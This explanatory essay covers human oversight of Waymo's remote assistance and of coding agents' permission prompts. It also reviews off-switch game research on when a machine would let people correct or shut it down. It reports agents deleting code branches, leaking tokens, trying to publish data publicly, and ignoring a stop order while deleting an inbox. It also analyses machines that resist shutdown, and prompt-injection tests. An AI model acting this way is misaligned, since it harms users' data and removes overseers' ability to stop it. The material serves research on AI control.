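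The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). The agency has not said that an answer from remote staff played a part in either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, began examining whether the 2025 recall had fixed the fault, because most of the violations came after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

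### Advisers or drivers

Waymo says its agents give advice and do not drive, because the car remains in control of steering, braking and every other real-time driving task. In an independent audit in 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD found that the programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but in February it said nobody had used the tool outside training.

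Markey pressed Waymo on this at a Senate hearing in early February. In his letter, he asked whether remote staff could change a vehicle's path, whether they held driving licences, where they worked and how quickly they could respond. If they are drivers, the public needs to know which country's licensing rules apply to them and who is accountable for their mistakes. Waymo replied that all its agents hold driving licences, including those in the Philippines, who also train in local American road rules.

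Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues that the agents are drivers even though they do not steer. In his view, an agent who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he also rejects Waymo's description of an agent's answer as just one additional input, because an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, yet the person pressing it is driving.

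The dispute also affects how regulators might classify the cars. On the scale engineers use, a Level 2 car needs constant human supervision, a Level 3 car relies on a person to take over when the system requests it, and a Level 4 car needs no supervision within its permitted area. Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. Smith bases the level on what the car does while it waits. He considers Level 4 correct if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, but thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

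The incident on 12 January supports Koopman's view of the agent's influence. The agent could not operate the controls, but apparently decided with a one-word answer whether the car would pass the bus. Waymo's description better fits other requests, such as ones the car resolves before anyone replies. The agent's role varies with the question, so a licensing rule for the whole job would have to be written for the questions where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

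### Advice the car may refuse

Waymo presents the car's ability to reject advice as a safeguard against agents who miss something, outdated video, and intruders who gain access to the system. The safeguard works best when the car has its own evidence, as it did when it detected the cyclist, and is much weaker when the car asks about something its sensors could not settle. On 12 January, the car was free to reject the answer "No", but it had asked because it was unsure about the bus.

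Letting the car refuse advice also reduces human control, because the car can reject good advice. If agents are right 95 per cent of the time, and following wrong advice does as much harm as refusing right advice, refusal helps only when the share of wrong advice the car rejects is more than 19 times the share of right advice it rejects.

Whether letting the car refuse advice reduces harm depends on whether the advice is to move or to stop. If the agent wrongly suggests moving, the car might hit someone, while refusing a correct suggestion to move usually just leaves it stopped. If the first mistake is 100 times as harmful, refusal reduces harm even when the car cannot tell good advice from bad. For advice to stop, the harms are reversed, and refusal would reduce harm only if the car were about 1,900 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. A designer could therefore let a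 car refuse advice to move but require it to follow advice to stop. The blackout is a reminder that a stopped car can also do harm if it blocks an ambulance.

Other companies divide authority differently. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a choice that would take it outside its permitted behaviour, an agent approves it. This is close to consent, although the vehicle can still reject or delay what agents suggest. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. This lets them move a stranded car, but a poor connection matters much more when a person is steering.

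At Waymo, an agent normally helps only after the car asks. If the car makes a mistake and doesn't ask, no agent is watching for it, and people on the street may have to act. In early March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road in Austin while attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting, and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach the company's specialists, got in, and drove it into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. This took less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route.

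## Coding agents: what people approve when asked again and again

A Waymo employee answers a car's question and is then free to help other cars, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may get hundreds of questions a day from the same agent. A coding agent is a program built on a large language model that writes software and also acts on the user's computer. It can read files, run commands and send data elsewhere, so it can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code, such as deleting a shared database or publishing a password. At first, makers of these agents relied heavily on user consent, with a separate prompt for almost every action. Tests and surveys from 2026 suggest that people stop checking what they approve when they are asked this often.

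### From constant prompts to an automated check

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, and waited for approval before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and that many stopped paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's staff had seen the agent delete shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copy an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and try to alter a live database.

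Many users turned off the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. For these users, the chance that the controller asks, which is the first factor in the correction probability, was often zero.

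On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A separate model reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. Routine steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. The program goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If there is no user to ask, the program shuts the agent down.

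False alarms alone should rarely trigger this return to manual approval. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to accumulate 20 unrelated false alarms. When the prompts return, the agent has therefore probably kept trying something the check blocks, although the check could also be wrongly blocking one legitimate task repeatedly.

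Users play a smaller part in correcting errors under this protocol because another machine stops most of the wrong actions. They see a dangerous action beforehand only if the agent asks about it or blocks accumulate. Whether this makes the work safer depends on how well people were checking actions previously.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic had a research company run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

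They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to work out the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

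Every tester saw the prompt, had no deadline and could block the command by refusing, so the 13.6 per cent mostly reflects how often testers noticed the danger. Under the rule for asking, prompts this ineffective prevent only about a seventh of the loss from dangerous commands, and they still interrupt the user for every safe one.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the check missed (5 per cent) than those it blocked (15 per cent), a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100 studies. A person might do better if the check handled the routine prompts and passed on a few doubtful ones, because these testers were answering all the routine prompts as well.

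Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared.

The study has other weaknesses as a guide to what happens at work. The testers used a practice environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about, and a developer with a live database at stake may read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement of the new default. Still, even if developers on their own projects caught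 three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch less than half as many as the check did.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

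### When people do catch overreach

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and more overreach by the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

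The group with standing rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, judging by the number that went through. Yan reports that this rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review, which implies rates of about 60 and 54 per cent for those two. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

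People thus judged actions about as well as automated review did in Yan's study, and far worse in Anthropic's. The studies used different tasks and automated reviewers, and bad actions were also more frequent in Yan's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day should have been refused, and participants had just practised judging examples of each kind. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A long run of harmless commands encourages complacency, as reliable automation generally does.

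Standing rules did badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants did not check the remaining ones more carefully, and writing the rules took up much of the time saved.

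### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task and wait for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and it arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task.

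Rejection rates are a poor measure of scrutiny, though. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9 per cent of them, so a 3 per cent rejection rate could as easily be too high as too low. People also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as preferring a different design or changing their minds about what they want after reading the plan.

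A plan also gives the user more to object to. Suppose that it contains 16 separate decisions and the user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single command. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39,

so a plan of that length would produce the observed rejection rate even if people examined each decision no more carefully than a command. To show that plans get better scrutiny, an experimenter would have to put the same dangerous step into a plan for some testers and a command prompt for others.

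Other evidence suggests that plans are where users have something to contribute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. When an agent asks a user to approve one command, it is asking about how to do the work, which users mostly leave to the agent.

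Approval prompts often give users little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and diffs (the exact lines a change would add or remove) carry the most information, but that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line raw command. Even a short command can be impossible to judge, because it may start a script whose contents the user cannot see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear; some reports fall into both groups.

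*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports the idea that people check better when they have something concrete to check. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without close review. General carefulness about code made no clear difference. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest.

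Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general, so they are better evidence of which habits go together than of how common each one is.

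Approving a plan can also miss errors, because an agent can depart from the plan when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved the plan would have seen nothing wrong with the plan itself. The automated check blocked the second attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. Approving plans and checking actions therefore catch different errors, and a protocol can use both.

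### What the automated check misses

Before the check became the default, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent, which is consistent with the 11 per cent it missed in the study of testers. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed.

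In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. The person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it, though other people can misread it as the check did. Anthropic therefore called the check a large improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who read each one. Its announcement of the new default still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

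Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour and that the check is better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects that the check would still miss 11 per cent of dangerous actions. If an agent attempted one dangerous action a month, a user who caught 13.6 per cent would let through more than ten a year. The check would let through about 1.3, but even one could be enough to lose a database.

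Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check switched on. The success rate was 5.8 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent with its own automated reviewer. But OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

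Most of the difference between the two products came from the underlying models, so these figures are weaker evidence about the two checks than they seem. Without a check, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which left the check almost nothing to stop. Without OpenAI's reviewer, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of those.

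Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any check could spot a harmful program that an agent runs while following the instructions for apparently ordinary software. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause serious harm. The great strength of this approach is that it does not depend on people noticing problems, which they often fail to do. However, someone has to set up access by hand to each new thing the agent needs, and an agent confined to a safe area cannot do jobs that require access to live systems.

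### Who stops whom

Users can also correct an agent without being asked, by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

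Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong, in effect replacing consent with an informal veto. This makes sense when an agent takes a wrong approach to a problem, because the user can stop it and most of the work is easy to undo. Watching helps much less against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone reads it. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

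More interruptions do not necessarily mean more errors caught, either. Users gave the agent missing technical information or a correction in only 32 per cent of interruptions. They also interrupted because the agent was too slow or because they had enough help to carry on alone. If the same share applies to experienced users, they stepped in with information or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns. Experienced users may also have been working on harder tasks, which need more help.

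The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This increase suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but does not show that the agent stopped at the right moments or that its questions were necessary.

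The agent's reasons for stopping affect what a person can correct. In 35 per cent of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked the user to clarify a vague request. It sought approval or confirmation for an action in only 11 per cent. Most of these questions therefore resemble the ones LookOut asked about calendars, where the user is the authority on the answer. People should be good at answering them, and the answers prevent wasted work.

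### Proposed rules for when an agent should ask

If people check badly when they get too many prompts, an agent should save its questions for the cases that most need them. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common protocol for contact between agents and people. Under it, an agent asks when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent has used up its allowed steps or is stuck in a loop.

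The protocol also matches the message format to the reason for contact. When the agent needs permission, it asks a yes-or-no question and stops until the person answers. When it needs clarification, it offers a choice between options. It can also request missing information, such as a file, or send a notification, which needs no answer and lets the agent carry on. If a reply is slow, the agent can save its state and resume when the answer arrives, so the person does not have to be at the screen.

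Liang and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on one simulated case, in which an agent repairs a faulty online service and consults an engineer twice. This example shows that the messages can work together, but not that people would catch more errors. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted similar triggers. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had interrupted an agent for using too much time or money, 63 per cent wanted a check-in when it used more of either than expected, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

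Governments and companies have proposed much the same. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to require human approval at chosen points, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Microsoft has told the US government that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, made the user watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refused some risky tasks. None of these proposals includes a test like Anthropic's, in which someone slips in a dangerous action and counts how many people stop it.

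The three triggers in *A2H* would fail in different ways. A confidence threshold cannot catch confident mistakes, and KnowNo's cut-off had the same limitation with robots. A step limit catches an agent that is stuck, but not one that deletes a database in a single step. The trigger for irreversible actions is the most promising against serious harm, because it depends on the type of action rather than the agent's confidence in its plan.

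Asking only about irreversible actions would also produce few prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so if the same share of those were irreversible, a user would get roughly one prompt every three sessions. That is far from the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing, but a user who rarely sees a prompt, and finds it harmless nearly every time, might still learn to click through it.

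It is hard to recognise which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file does far more harm if there is no backup, and the agent may be wrong about whether there is one. A list of commands that always need approval avoids relying on the agent's judgement, but it will flag many harmless uses and miss harmful scripts with ordinary names.

The right number of questions also varies from person to person. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of work accounted for only 2 per cent. An agent could learn each user's preferences from past answers, but repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *Let the Agent Do It?* after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. An agent that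 learned from a tired user would stop asking about actions the user had approved without checking.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because the user may object only to that command or to the whole approach. An agent that assumes the objection is only to the command may try to reach the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt let users say which they mean. They also describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm at points during a task over confirming only at the end. Confirming during the task would let users reject an approach before the agent had finished carrying it out.

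Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from this position, because customers get more done when their agents stop less often, but the study of testers supports it for routine prompts. The study does not support dropping approval for rare, irreversible actions, which nobody has tested separately.

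Whatever triggers a request for approval, something other than the agent has to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her rule was only an instruction, which the model could fail to follow. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, so the agent cannot skip a required question by forgetting to ask.

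## The off-switch game: when a machine gains by letting a human decide

Permission rules like Claude Code's work only while the agent cannot get around the program that enforces them, so some theorists have asked when a controller that could bypass its operator would do better by waiting for the operator's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model. It responds to a worry that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that is off cannot reach its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Theorists call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

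### Three moves and their payoffs

The players are a human and a machine. The machine is considering one action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Both aim to get the human as much value as possible.

The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead (U) or presses the off switch (0).

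If the machine decides alone, the best average payoff it can get is max(E[U], 0), where U is the value of the action and 0 is the value of not acting. If it waits, a perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the average payoff is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

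Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Move | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4, which is the expected harm the human prevents. If the action were certain to be good, the human would never stop it, and waiting would gain nothing.

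The result depends on the human's decision being linked to U. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the machine would do better to act without waiting. A machine that treats its operator as a source of random failures therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

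0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Once e exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, and the machine does better by acting. The calculation is the earlier rule for asking, with p = 0.6, q = 1 − e, r = e and no penalty for interruption. The machine now applies the rule itself, using its estimates of its own reliability and the human's.

The human may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In this example, a human who caught only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would still be worth waiting for if they blocked fewer than about 9 per cent of good ones.

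Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human decides wrongly 12 per cent of the time when U is 10 or −10, and 45 per cent of the time when it is 1 or −1. This assumption is optimistic about human supervision. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had a great deal at stake but still made the mistake, because they did not know that the computer was wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this model of human error and allows for other kinds of irrationality.

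If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves, is

σ²S − |μ|C.

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the chance that the human overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random. C includes mistaken overrides, so it differs from the correction probability.

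On this account, a machine should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car already has the correct objective, and giving the toddler an off switch would not make the trip safer.

### What happens as the machine learns

The incentive to wait shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the action is still worth either +10 or −10, and the machine gives probability p to the good value, waiting for a perfect human raises the expected value by 10(1 − p) for any p above one half. If the human errs with probability e, waiting helps only if e is below 1 − p, so the machine should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

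| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Gain from waiting for a perfect human | Highest human error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by letting a human decide, and will act if there is any chance that the human would wrongly stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a machine that learns people's preferences from the signals they send. If the human is not fully rational, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not.

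A designer could keep the machine uncertain on purpose, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a machine that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. They do not consider this a fault if the machine's model of the person is correct, because a machine that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order. For example, a self-driving car should yield control to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to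 a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, sees a more serious problem, which is that the game leaves out one of the machine's options. The machine can refuse to be switched off, learn what people want by observing them, and then act on that. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the argument, along with an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. In the numerical example, a machine that could discover U for itself would get 6 this way, as much as it would get by waiting for a perfect human and more than the 6 − 10e it would get by waiting for one who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information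 about U.

Russell replied that a machine that is still uncertain will act cautiously and ask permission, even to keep observing if that could do any harm. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. If its goal ended up only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9 per cent of the value they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

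Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before the machine is certain. It can also predict that it will reach this point and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky thinks that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would lead the machine to learn values far from human ones.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the machine could settle on a wrong goal that no evidence would correct. The game can't be used to resolve this, because it takes the machine's starting beliefs as given. But the gain from waiting depends only on how confident the machine is, so a confident machine has no incentive to wait, whether or not its confidence is justified. Russell's defence works if the designers chose the right starting beliefs, but people want an off switch mainly as protection against designers'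 mistakes.

### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the machine values the plan at 2 or 54.

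The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but both values it considers possible for the plan are higher than the value of the safe action (1) or of shutting down (0). Nothing the human says about θ can change its choice, so it starts the risky plan and ignores an order to stop. The loss of 50 occurs in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

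If engineers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then shut the machine down if it does something else. This is worth 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the hard-coding fails if the machine can find a course of action in which the switch does not work. Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a sound machine switches itself off. If the reward equals what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, the machine still avoids the switch when doing so brings even a small benefit.

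Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that overrides everything else, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. Adam Gleave, who works on AI safety, replied in a discussion that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but much less has to go right for a small module to work than for a complete model of what people value.

A machine's model can also be wrong because it leaves out something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that a machine with such a model disobeys too often, because orders that make sense only in light of the missing consideration look like mistakes. A machine whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient than it needs to be but still learns what the person wants. They conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

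They also propose a test in which the machine obeys its first ten orders without question and, after each one, checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. A machine with the right kind of model nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something, and the machine keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when the model was missing considerations and did no harm when it wasn't. Carey found a case the test would miss. If the machine cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, it will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then carry out the bad action every time.

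### More rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, so the machine gives up no later rewards by switching off. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. In the first round, the machine proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that this action is bad. But the other action might be worth something in the 99 remaining rounds, so the machine does nothing for the rest of the round, stays on, and proposes the other action in the next round.

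Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this problem. A human who wants the machine to try something else can say "wait", so an order to shut down means that nothing else is worth trying. This solution depends on the human choosing correctly between "wait" and "shut down", which is harder if the machine proposes a long plan in which each step depends on earlier answers.

Freedman and Gleave suggest breaking plans into steps small enough for a person to judge, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the job. If there is a penalty for asking, the machine will skip any question whose penalty exceeds its expected benefit. In the example above, a machine that is 99 per cent confident will not ask if the penalty is more than 0.1. Freedman and Gleave point out that nobody would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. Their robot sometimes acts without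 asking but would still shut down if told to, and they argue for treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. In the paper's first example, a user wants to delete some files, and the machine has code to do it. Only the user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. In both cases, the two possibilities are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

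| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose first that the machine always waits. A user with version 1.0 faces an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. Each version is equally likely, so the expected value is 1.

Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only if the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The expected value is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75. All of the improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because they didn't know it was compatible.

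This is the pair's best plan, and under it the machine bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both want the same thing. In the original game, these conditions guaranteed that waiting was never worse than acting.

If the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always wait for the human's decision, but it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that such a machine still shuts down when a vigilant human would want it to, provided that, among other conditions, it knows what the human has observed and the human never requests a needless shutdown.

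Between these extremes, telling the human more can make the machine wait less. Garber and colleagues show this in an example with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best by waiting every time. The user refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, which gives an expected value of 1. If the machine ran type A code without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

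If the user sees the full number, they also let the code run on version 1.1, because the average there is positive. Running type A code without asking then makes no difference on version 1.1, where the user would have allowed it anyway, and still gains 1 on version 1.0. The machine now does better by bypassing the user for type A code, which raises the expected value to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it waited every time.

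Giving the machine less information can also make it wait less. In all these cases, better information never lowers the value of the best joint plan. Garber and colleagues argue that less waiting still matters because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people want, and then a plan that maximises it by avoiding shutdown can be bad.

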